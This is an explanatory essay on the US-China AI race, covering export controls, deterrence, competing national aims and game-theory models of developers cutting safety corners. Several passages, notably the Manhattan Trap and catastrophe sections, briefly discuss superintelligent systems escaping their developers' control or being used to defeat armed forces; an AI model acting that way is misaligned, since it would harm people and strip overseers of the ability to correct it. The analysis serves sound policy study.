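# The Geopolitics of an AI Arms Race: Chip Supply, Export Controls and Deterrence

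## What is meant by an AI arms race?

"AI arms race" usually refers to the competition between states, above all the United States and China, to build the most capable artificial intelligence and use it in their armed forces and economies. In 2015 a group of AI and robotics researchers warned in an open letter that autonomous weapons could set off a global arms race. Politicians now apply the phrase, or the shorter "AI race", to almost any contest over AI. The White House, for example, called its AI Action Plan of July 2025 "Winning the Race". Scholars of international relations use "arms race" more strictly, and several analysts deny that the competition over AI is one.

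### How scholars recognise an arms race

In an arms race, two or more rivals build up their forces unusually fast in response to one another. Britain and Germany did so with battleships before the First World War, and the United States and the Soviet Union with nuclear weapons. A state that only replaces old equipment with new is modernising rather than racing, even if it has a rival in mind.

*Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), by the defence analyst Paul Scharre, applies a test that Michael Wallace proposed in 1979. Under this test, two or more countries are in an arms race if their rivalry causes abnormal growth in their military spending at the same time. They must also be roughly comparable in strength and have closely linked foreign and defence policies. Normal growth is 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, while growth in an arms race exceeds 10 per cent and can reach 25.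 Scharre thought that the United States and China arguably met the other conditions, but that spending on military AI fell far short. One estimate put American military research on AI at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 per cent of the defence budget. In a podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put the share at roughly 1 per cent and described an "adoption competition" rather than an arms race.

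Those figures are now out of date. Of the $1,450 billion the Pentagon requested in April, the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) lists $102.5 billion, or 7 per cent, for AI and autonomous systems. Of that $102.5 billion, $46 billion would pay for AI computing infrastructure. Another $53.6 billion would go to a drone programme that includes container platforms, leased logistics sites and defences against enemy drones, so not all of it is AI in the ordinary sense. The lines labelled as AI come to $48.9 billion, or 3.4 per cent of the total request. Funding would grow even faster for the Pentagon's group for autonomous systems, known as DAWG, which received $225.9 million in 2026. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) put the group's 2027 request at $54.6 billion.

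Congress will probably not pay for most of this. All of the $102.5 billion is in a $350 billion package that depends on a special budget bill, separate from the annual defence bill. After the November elections, McDougall (2026), in *Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown*, judged that bill unlikely to go ahead. President Trump renewed the call for it days later (Rainey, 2026, *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package*), but the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee said it was "not going to happen" (Newsroom America, 2026, *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill*). The Senate Appropriations Committee's far smaller alternative, *Defense, 2027*, lists $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems. Even so, that sum includes an extra $3 billion for DAWG, about thirteen times what the group had the year before. American spending on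 military AI is therefore rising very fast from a small base. Wallace's test also requires a matching surge in China, which cannot be judged from an American budget.

### Three contests under one name

Part of the confusion comes from the word "AI", which covers three different contests. One is over the military use of AI in weapons, intelligence, planning and cyber operations. This is the closest to a traditional arms race, and the budget figures above relate to it.

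Another contest is over the most capable general-purpose models, which can write software, prove theorems or draft a report without being designed specifically for any of these tasks. People in the field call these models, and the companies that build them, frontier AI. The goal that worries strategists is superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how it might arrive suddenly, as AI systems help design better AI systems, which are in turn better at designing their successors. The first state to reach superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all others and keep doing so.

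The third contest, over economic adoption, is slower but may matter more in the long run. Scharre compares AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine, and points to the gains of countries that industrialised early. Between 1830 and 1890, output per head more than doubled in Britain and Germany but rose only 7 per cent in Russia, which industrialised late. By 1900 Europe had 62 per cent of the world's manufacturing, which also gave it military power.

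The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that AI lacks the finish line that a race normally has. They say that rivals soon copy military advances and that customers readily switch between companies' models. They concede that self-improving AI could be an exception, but expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to slow the leader until others catch up. Much of the disagreement about racing is over whether self-improvement compounds quickly. If it does, a lead of a few months in frontier models could be decisive. Otherwise, a lead is worth about as much as in any other important industry. Rendall and colleagues add that states may race merely because a lead might be decisive.

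### How a frontier model is made

Developers train frontier models on tens of thousands of AI chips connected in a data centre. These chips are processors built to do enormous numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), chiefly from the American company Nvidia. The computing power they supply for training or running a model is called compute.

The model is a mathematical formula with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called weights. At first the weights are random and the model produces gibberish. During training, the chips run the model on a passage of text, have it predict the next word or piece of a word, and compare the prediction with what follows. They then adjust every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Over trillions of repetitions the model learns grammar, facts and a fair amount of reasoning,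 because all of these help with prediction. In a further round of training, it answers questions and attempts tasks such as programming problems. People, other models or automatic checks score the results, and the chips adjust the weights to make high-scoring results more likely.

Training produces a file of weights. To serve users, the developer loads copies of that file onto chips, which calculate each answer piece by piece. This stage, called inference, uses compute for as long as anyone uses the model.

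A rule of thumb gives the scale of the first round of training. The number of calculations is about six times the number of weights times the number of word-pieces in the training text. Take a model with one trillion weights, all of them active in every prediction, and ten trillion word-pieces of text:

6 × 10¹² × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁵ calculations

A chip that sustains 400 trillion calculations a second would need about 4,800 years for this. Twenty thousand such chips need about three months.

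For over a decade, more compute has meant more capable models because it lets developers train larger models, on more text, with more practice at hard tasks. But as Arbel and Tokson note, performance rises with the logarithm of compute, so each further gain of about the same size takes several times as much compute as the last. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers, so that extra compute during use also improves its answers. A country short of chips can therefore train fewer large models and run fewer copies of them. Better methods can make up for some of this shortage. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable reasoning model, R1, four months after o1.

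As of December 2026, the leading American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their main Chinese rivals, including DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, publish many of their systems as open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The US government promotes the industry, buys from it through the Pentagon, and regulates chip sales through the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). China's leadership directs money and industrial policy towards AI and domestically made chips. Both countries' industries depend on foreign suppliers. Taiwan's factories make a large share of the world's advanced chips, South Korea supplies much of the memory used with them, and the Netherlands and Japan build machines that advanced chip factories cannot run without.

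### How AI differs from missiles

AI is mostly a civilian product that private companies build for profit, unlike a missile, which has one purpose and is ordered by a government. James Lewis's *AI and Arms Races*, an essay for the Washington think tank CEPA, observes that revenue and market share measure success in this business better than any military statistic. Governments can buy from these companies, regulate them or try to speed up their work, but do not run them as they ran their nuclear weapons programmes.

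Another difficulty is that rivals cannot count each other's AI capabilities as they could, if imperfectly, count battleships or missile silos in earlier arms races. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, point out that the same model can write a legal brief or a fraudulent email, with nothing for an inspector to see. They conclude that treaties that rely on counting and capping weapons cannot work for AI. Tests of what a model can do are not a good substitute, since they are imprecise and often inaccurate. Rendall and colleagues warn that two governments could therefore disagree about who is stronger and go to war, each expecting to win.

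AI models can also be copied. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it wherever there are enough chips, whereas stealing a missile yields only one missile. Developers can also copy a model without stealing its weights through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Arbel and Tokson cite Anthropic's account of distillation campaigns by DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, which involved more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Published papers and engineers who change employers also spread the methods.

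The machinery behind AI is harder to copy. Arbel and Tokson cite stealth aircraft and the most advanced machines for printing circuits onto chips as examples of leads that have lasted for decades, both of which depend on industrial skill that nobody can download. Chips are also expensive, and few places can make them. American policy has therefore concentrated on chips, although Lewis doubts that this can work, since a rival can pool many weaker chips or make its software more efficient.

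### The security dilemma

Two rivals may end up in an arms race that neither wanted. The political scientist Robert Jervis explained in 1978 how this can happen through the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe.

Suppose state A trains a model to find flaws in the software of its own power grid so its engineers can fix them. The same model could find flaws in state B's grid. B knows about the model but cannot be sure of A's intentions, so it builds a similar one and, as insurance, looks for ways into A's network. A's precaution has helped create a new threat to A, which now has a reason to build a stronger tool.

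Making a rival less secure can sometimes be worthwhile because it may discourage an attack, as Charles Glaser has argued. But the rival's response can leave both sides poorer and no safer. Scharre worries most about speed. If one military hands decisions to machines because they react faster, its opponent may feel it has to do the same, even if the machines decide badly. Automated trading has caused a similar problem in stock markets, but regulators there can halt trading when prices plunge, whereas no regulator has authority over states.

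Talk of a race can also worsen the dilemma. Arbel and Tokson argue that each side sees the other's new investments as proof that the race is real, so a mistaken belief in a race may start one. How far this has already happened depends on what each government is trying to achieve.

### Deterrence and the second strike

States that cannot remove a threat usually try to deter it by persuading the other side that acting would leave it worse off. Schaub (2009) describes a would-be attacker as comparing the expected value of defiance with that of compliance. The defender can make defiance less attractive by denial, which reduces the benefits the attacker expects, or by punishment, which increases the harm it expects.

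A hypothetical invasion illustrates the difference between deterrence by denial and deterrence by punishment. A state values an island at 100, gives an invasion a 60 per cent chance of success, and expects to lose 20 whether or not it succeeds. Its expected gain is 60 − 20 = 40, compared with zero for not invading, so it attacks. If the defender mines the beaches and reduces the chance of success to 10 per cent, the expected gain falls to 10 − 20 = −10, and denial deters the invasion. The defender could instead leave the beaches open and threaten retaliation that would inflict a further loss of 100. If the attacker thinks retaliation is 50 per cent likely, the expected gain is 60 − 20 − 50 = −10, and punishment deters it. If the attacker thinks retaliation is only 10 per cent likely, the expected gain is 60 − 20 − 10 = 30, and it invades.

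The U.S. Air Force's *Deterrence* (2020), a short statement of doctrine, bases deterrence on capability, credibility and communication. The defender must have the means to carry out its threat. The opponent must believe that the defender would do so, a condition that was not met in the last invasion in the example. The message must also reach the opponent, who needs to know which actions would trigger the threat.

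Nuclear deterrence rests mainly on the threat of punishment, so a state must be able to strike back after being attacked, as Albert Wohlstetter argued in RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958). Deterrence therefore depends on how many of a country's missiles would survive a surprise attack, and even a few that are sure to survive may deter a much stronger enemy. Nuclear powers hide missiles in submarines and move launchers around on trucks to protect this second-strike capability. Some analysts fear that a sufficiently advanced AI could find those submarines and trucks. Others propose applying deterrence to AI development itself through Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals would sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance.

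## Are the United States and China racing for the same thing?

American politicians often describe the competition as a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as a capable person, and from there to superintelligence. China's government has shown little interest in such a race in public. Its plans mostly concern using AI in factories, hospitals and offices, and making the chips to run it. American officials disagree among themselves about what winning would mean.

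### American aims

The plainest official call for a race to AGI came in November 2024 from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which can only advise Congress. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes its recommendation of a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to and acquire AGI. The Manhattan Project was the secret government effort that built the first atomic bombs, so the commission had in mind much more than subsidies for private companies.

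According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, several Biden administration officials came to believe after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 that AGI could arrive soon and suddenly, and that the first country to build it might gain a lasting advantage. They wanted to slow China down, mainly by restricting its supply of chips.

President Trump kept the language of a race but changed much of the policy. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House called it imperative for America and its allies to win. Its measures are mostly industrial: fewer regulations, faster approval of data centres, more government purchases of AI and wider use of American technology abroad. David Sacks, then the White House "AI czar", said that winning meant "the world runs on the American technology stack" (chips, software and models). Another White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, called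 the idea of imminent AGI a distraction.

These two ideas of winning lead to opposite policies on chips. If AGI is a few years away and the first country to build it gains a decisive advantage, every advanced chip sold to China helps a rival. If the prize is market share, a Chinese developer that depends on Nvidia is a customer worth keeping. The Trump administration has often acted on the market-share view. In 2025 it decided to resume sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, which angered many national security experts, according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025). It later allowed conditional sales of the more powerful H200. Rendall and colleagues take the H200 decision as a sign that Washington has not consistently behaved as if it were racing.

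Trump's remarks in 2026 could fit either idea. In July he claimed a substantial lead over China while his officials looked into whether Chinese companies had distilled American models (IANS, *Trump Says US Leads China Substantially in AI Race*, 2026). In September he told reporters, "whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). Two weeks later, after a summit with Chinese president Xi Jinping, he rejected both a slowdown and cooperation with China on AI. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). In December he called the chip the most powerful weapon in the world, as Ilyukhin (2026) reported for the Russian state outlet Vesti, although his administration had approved sales of advanced chips to China.

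Leading Democrats talk about a race too. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a May 2025 Senate hearing at which Ted Cruz, a Republican, said America had to beat China, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, said "we want to win against China".

### Chinese aims

In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, set a goal of making the country a world leader in AI by 2030. American fears of losing a race date from that plan. China's more recent plans are mainly about adoption. Under the AI Plus programme of August 2025, the State Council wants AI agents, smart devices and similar products to reach an adoption rate of more than 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Transformer found no reference to AGI or superintelligence in the programme, whose most urgent aims are to boost the economy and cope with demographic change.

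China's current five-year plan, released in March 2026, mentions AGI only in a promise to "explore development paths" towards it. The plan's wording on semiconductors is far more urgent, with a call for "extraordinary measures" to overcome American export controls. Translation adds some confusion, because the Chinese term for AGI is closer to "general-purpose AI" and need not imply a machine that matches people at everything. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's top economic planning body, has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. That is less dramatic than comparing it to the atomic bomb, but it is still a large claim, since steam power helped Britain to build an empire.

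China presents itself abroad as a partner in AI development. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, three days after the White House published its Action Plan, Premier Li Qiang proposed an international organisation for AI cooperation, and China released a plan for global AI governance. The message appeals to developing countries that cannot build frontier models, and it suits Chinese companies that want the world to use their open-weight models.

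Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April 2026 that AGI was not the goal of Chinese policymakers. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026) describes China as running several other races at once. Chinese developers try to get more out of each chip, for example with models that activate only some of their weights for each piece of text. They release open-weight models so that others will build on them, and Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Chinese companies are also putting AI into cars, drones and robots, where they can draw on the country's manufacturing strength. One of them, Unitree, said it made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, also argues in *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) that the two powers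 are on different paths to AI leadership.

Sacks also thought of winning in terms of adoption, on a world scale, so it is too simple to say that America wants the frontier and China wants adoption. The companies differ more sharply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are openly trying to build AGI and have enormous sums to spend on it, while most of China's AI industry lacks both the money and the chips. China's armed forces and security agencies have long wanted AI for both attack and defence, so the military contest exists whatever either government thinks about AGI.

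### Choice or necessity?

Chan attributes China's approach partly to Beijing's priorities and partly to its shortage of chips and capital. Which reason counts for more matters a great deal, because a government that prefers adoption would still prefer it if chips became plentiful, while one that is only short of chips might start racing as soon as it could.

There is some evidence that Chinese companies focus less on scale because they have to. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that it would make no sense for Chinese companies, with fewer advanced chips and less money, to bet everything on scale. The chief executives of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want AGI, and in September 2025 Alibaba's Eddie Wu set out a path beyond AGI to superintelligence. But Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while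 the four largest American cloud companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone.

Other evidence suggests that China's course is a choice. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying one of the chips that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Beijing seemed willing to give up some computing power in the short term to build up its own chipmakers. A government that expected the race to end within a few years would be more likely to take every chip it could get.

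China's emphasis on robots is ambiguous. Many American developers expect to reach AGI by training ever larger models on ever more compute. Some prominent Chinese scientists, including Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, think that true AGI must have a body and interact with the physical world. If they are right, the robots Chan presents as an alternative to the AGI race may also be a route to AGI. China's chip factories are ambiguous too. Chan describes the country's drive for self-sufficiency in semiconductors as "Manhattan Project-like", the phrase the American commission used about AGI. The chips could run hospital software or train a superintelligence, and the government does not have to decide which in advance.

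### How companies promoted the race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, thinks the race to superintelligence is largely fictional. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he calls the story that China is in such a race "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He and three co-authors traced how technology companies have used the story, and one of the co-authors sets out much of their evidence in Transformer.

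In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. Opponents of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, ran a website arguing that the bill would let China take the lead. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for the site. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its proposals for the AI Action Plan, including in its case for looser copyright rules on training data.

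Defence contracts were another incentive. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, warned a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale had won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. In a full-page newspaper advertisement the day after Trump's 2025 inauguration, Wang told him that "America Must Win the AI War". Rendall and colleagues liken this to earlier cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated a foreign threat.

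The threat may still be real. People who profit from a warning may also believe it, and the companies have drawn opposite conclusions from the supposed race. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chip exports so that China cannot catch up, while Nvidia says that America wins by selling its technology to the world. China's State Council also set its own goal of world leadership in AI in its 2017 plan, independently of American companies.

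Some of the companies that helped to popularise the idea of a race have since changed their position. In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed. Superville and Tang report that Trump objected, saying he did not want to lose the lead over China.

A passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the existing race to AGI as one among mostly American companies. This description fits what can be observed in both countries better than a race between the two states does. It also means that the leading American developers would feel almost as much pressure if China dropped out.

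### A race that makes itself real

Paul Triolo, a technology analyst, argued in *A Costly Illusion of Control* (The Cairo Review, 2025) that the belief in a race was already helping to create one. American officials feared that China would reach AGI first, so they restricted its access to chips. Beijing learned from the restrictions that it could not rely on foreign suppliers, and it mobilised the state to replace them. People in Washington who already believe in a race then see China's chip programme as proof of it.

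Chan's testimony supports the middle step. American measures against the telecoms company Huawei during Trump's first term, followed by the wider export controls of 2022 and 2023, shocked Chinese leaders into making self-sufficiency in semiconductors a priority. But Triolo's account leaves out that the ambition predates these measures. Chan notes that China announced plans in 2014 to lead every major part of the industry by 2030. American policy accelerated an existing effort and made it more urgent.

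Talk of a race also affects arguments inside China. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at the Shanghai conference in July 2025 when the White House published its Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. One Chinese participant said the plan made it very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures. Such measures would need the cooperation of Chinese AI companies, which Triolo sees as more peaceful than Washington does. Triolo writes that China's most advanced developers are civilian and have little or no connection with the military. American officials are unlikely to find this reassuring, since a civilian model can be put to military use later.

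### What evidence would settle the question?

Those who doubt that China is racing rely mainly on what its government has published and what outsiders can see. A secret programme would leave fewer traces than an open one, so it is unclear how much the lack of visible evidence should count.

Suppose an analyst starts with a 30 per cent chance that Beijing is racing to superintelligence. If it is, the analyst expects to find clear signs half the time. If it is not, misleading signs will still turn up 5 per cent of the time. When a search finds nothing, the chance that China is racing becomes

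(0.3 × 0.5) ÷ (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.95) ≈ 0.18

The search lowered the estimate from 30 to 18 per cent, which is useful but far from conclusive. Finding clear signs would have raised it to about 81 per cent. The figures are invented, but they show why an analyst can be fairly relaxed about China today and still change their mind quickly.

The clearest sign that a state is racing to superintelligence would probably be how it allocates scarce chips. A state that wanted superintelligence as soon as possible would take chips from less urgent uses and give them to one or two developers. Beijing already has an agency that could do this, since the National Development and Reform Commission, as Triolo points out, approves AI data centres and tracks the country's compute. But in spring 2026 Transformer found no concerted move to centralise compute.

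State funding is easier to observe but is a weaker guide to intentions. According to Chan, robots and other physical uses of AI are a key target for China's new $138 billion venture capital fund. The state-owned Bank of China has announced a trillion yuan of AI investment, but money spread across a whole industry is poor evidence of a race to AGI. Large, sustained grants to a few frontier model developers would be much better evidence.

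Secrecy should increase if governments come to see frontier models as strategic weapons. Rendall and colleagues do not yet find secrecy or technology controls on the scale of the nuclear arms race. Leading Chinese developers publish their weights and detailed technical reports, which is hard to reconcile with treating the models as weapons. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a Reuters report that hints at more caution, saying China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States. A sudden end to open releases would be a warning sign, but an ambiguous one, because American companies keep their best models closed for commercial reasons.

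Leaders' statements are the weakest evidence, because they commit a government to little and it may have reasons to sound bolder or more modest than it is. They are more informative when they match what the government does. China's official language about adoption fits its spending on robots and its tolerance of open releases. Trump's talk of winning at all costs fits less well with his approval of chip sales to China.

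After reviewing the evidence in October 2026, Rendall and colleagues concluded that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". That is probably the best reading for now, but it relies largely on public behaviour, and Chinese leaders could change course without announcing it. Rendall and colleagues also warn that China may feel compelled to race if it comes to believe that the United States already is.

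## Does racing make AI less safe?

Testing a model, guarding its weights and checking that it behaves as intended all take time and staff. A developer that fears being overtaken may skip some of this work, and its rivals may then do the same. Rendall and colleagues add that a race would encourage secrecy and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research. Several researchers have tried to make the argument precise with game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others decide. They reach different conclusions about whether rivals can avoid a race, mainly because they make different assumptions about what the rivals want and fear.

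### A model of cutting corners

The best-known model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so every precaution slows it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

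A team gets 1 if it builds a safe AI, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if any team's AI causes a disaster. Here e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's skill, with the leader ahead by a gap D. If the leader chooses safety s, the rival can overtake only by cutting its own safety below s − D. It would then win, and its AI would work safely with a probability of just under s − D. If the rival stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability s, which is worth s(1 − e) to the rival. Cutting corners therefore pays only if

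s − D > s(1 − e), which means s > D/e

The highest safety level the leader can choose without tempting the rival to overtake is D/e, or 1 if D/e is greater than 1.

Suppose the gap is 0.3. At an enmity of 0.5, the leader can keep safety at 0.6, which leaves a 40 per cent risk of disaster. The rival's expected payoff is about 0.3 whether it overtakes or stays behind, so it has no reason to cut its own safety further. At an enmity of 1, the leader can keep safety at only 0.3, and the risk rises to 70 per cent even though neither team is less skilled.

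These figures are best cases. If the rival has already dropped all its precautions, the leader must keep its safety below 0.3 to stay ahead, even at an enmity of 0.5. The rival gains nothing by restoring its precautions, because it is losing anyway.

A larger gap allows more safety, which supports one argument for racing. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that a healthy American lead would leave room to slow down and "cash in" part of it for safety work. But the steps a country takes to widen its lead may also make its rival more hostile. If those steps raised the lead, D, from 0.3 to 0.4 and hostility, e, from 0.5 to 0.8, the level of safety the lead allows would fall from 0.6 to 0.5. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that the United States would use its lead for safety. They say the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence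 would be aligned (pursue the goals people intend). They add that the plan assumes China would not go to war while the United States pulled ahead.

The model's most surprising result is that more information can increase the risk. Suppose two teams have maximum enmity, and their skill can fall anywhere between 0 and 2. If neither team knows anyone's skill, including its own, both choose complete safety and there is no risk. If each team knows only its own skill, the risk is 33 per cent, and if both know everything it is about 42 per cent. A team has a reason to take more risk if it knows that it is weak or that a rival is close behind.

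Armstrong and colleagues overstate their result in the abstract when they write that danger grows the more teams know about their own and each other's capabilities. In their model, when skill differences and enmity are both small, it can be safer for every team to know everyone's skill than for each to know only its own. Complete ignorance is still the safest condition in every case they examine.

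More teams usually mean more danger. With five teams instead of two in the same example, the risk rises from zero to 60 per cent if no team knows any team's skill, including its own, and from 42 to 67 per cent if every team knows all the teams' skills. More teams can be safer only when each team knows just its own skill and skill matters a great deal, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field. At an enmity of 0.5, however, five teams are safer than two only where the risk is already about 5 per cent or less.

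### Two kinds of dilemma

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if they both held back. Neither can rely on the other's promise to hold back unless something enforces it, because each side gains by breaking its promise.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model the contest between two economies as a prisoner's dilemma. Each economy's security depends on how its AI compares with its rival's:

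security = own capability − ψ × rival's capability

Catalini and colleagues conclude that two rival economies will both cut work on alignment to the lowest level they can tolerate. In their model, this work slows the growth of capability, so an economy that slows down alone falls behind.

The formula has no term for catastrophe, and without one it need not produce a dilemma. Suppose racing gives an economy a capability of 10, holding back gives it 8, and ψ is 0.5. If both race, each scores 10 − 5 = 5. If both hold back, each scores 8 − 4 = 4. Both would rather race, and both score higher when they do. Mutual restraint looks better only if ψ is above 1 or if the formula includes the danger from misaligned AI. Catalini and colleagues discuss this danger, but they treat it as a future risk and defeat by a rival as an immediate one.

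*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from the assumption behind most calls for a race, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. But it argues that this assumption makes racing extremely dangerous. A rival would have good reason to attack the project before it was finished. If the developers lost control of a system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces, their own state would be in danger too. If they kept control, the few people in charge of the system could overthrow their own government.

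If both governments understand this, each would rather that neither built superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman call the resulting game a trust dilemma, in which a state races only if it expects the other to race. The table compares their illustrative payoffs with typical ones for a prisoner's dilemma. Each number is what one side gets.

| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
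| Both hold back | 3 | 10 |
| This side races alone | 5 | 2 |
| This side holds back alone | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the other side holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the other side races. In the trust dilemma, if the other side holds back, a side gets 10 for holding back too and 2 for racing. Mutual restraint is therefore stable in this second game, but so is a race, because neither side wants to be the only one to stop.

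If p is the chance that the other side holds back, holding back is worth 10p to a state and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). Holding back is better once p exceeds one in nine, or about 11 per cent, which is why Katzke and Futerman think that imperfect checks on an agreement could work. But this threshold depends on the payoff for mutual restraint. If that payoff were 3 instead of 10, the state would need to be at least 50 per cent sure that its rival would hold back.

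Katzke and Futerman also assume that states mainly want to survive. A government that wanted to dominate the world might value winning alone at more than 10, which would turn the game back into a prisoner's dilemma. Even a cautious government will not always hold back. In one of their examples, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States does not, which it considers just as bad. It therefore builds. It would hold back if it put the chance of China building at 5 per cent, so a mistaken belief that China is racing could start a race.

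### How bad would a catastrophe have to be?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a model in which either dilemma can arise to study a moratorium on superintelligence. Two states each choose whether to race or pause. Racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if the state wins, and pausing carries none. Winning safely is worth 1. If the winner takes all, losing to a rival that wins safely is worth 0. A catastrophe is worth −C to both states, so if C = 2, catastrophe is twice as far below defeat as victory is above it.

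When two equally capable states both pause, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning, which is worth 0.5. In the version of the model where cutting safety helps most, a state that races against a paused rival raises its chance of winning to 82 per cent. But 15 per cent of those wins end in catastrophe, so racing is worth

0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C)

This falls below 0.5 once C exceeds about 1.6. When C is lower than that, both states race whatever the other does, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Between 1.6 and about 8.9 they face a trust dilemma, and above 8.9 each would pause even if the other raced. Someone who expects an uncontrolled superintelligence to kill everyone might easily put C above 8.9, while an official who expects something like a bad industrial accident would put it far lower.

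A smaller prize makes restraint easier. If losing to a safe rival is worth 0.3 instead of 0, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. An unequal race can be harder to stop, because the weaker state may see the leader's pause as its best chance to catch up. With a lead of 0.2 on the model's scale and C at 2, the laggard races and the leader pauses, because the leader still has about a 62 per cent chance of winning.

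Roussel and colleagues think the perceived harm from losing control is rising, which would make a moratorium more likely. Their evidence includes open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that several governments set up in 2023 and 2024. President Trump's rejection of a slowdown in September 2026 is evidence against this. Their 15 per cent risk estimate comes from surveys of AI researchers, whose answers vary enormously.

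Fear of catastrophe may not be enough to stop a race that has already begun. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which states can race even though they expect to lose by it, because they expect to lose more by coming second. The paper concludes that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they don't change the payoffs. That would be true in a prisoner's dilemma, but in a trust dilemma a pause could help without changing the payoffs if it persuaded the other side that restraint was possible.

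*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental evidence consistent with the prediction that a team at a disadvantage will gamble. In each round of the game, a player earns more by choosing the unsafe option, whatever the other player does. Over the whole race, two players who always choose safety can expect 59 points each, while two who never do can expect 68 each, less whatever they lose to the risk of ruin. Once that risk exceeds about 13 per cent, both would do better by always playing safe, even though the unsafe option is still tempting in every round. A game played for points cannot show how a government would behave when its survival was at stake.

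### How Anthropic and its rivals have behaved

Most of these models treat a country as a single player, but companies decide when to train frontier AI systems. Anthropic is a useful test because it was founded with safety as its stated purpose and has changed its policy on pausing.

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy was to pause development of more capable models if its safeguards were inadequate, whatever its competitors did. It then dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, arguing that the world might be no safer if it stopped while less careful developers continued. Its revised policy still provides for a delay when it has a significant lead and the danger is serious. This closely matches the model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a developer has more room for safety precautions the further ahead it is.

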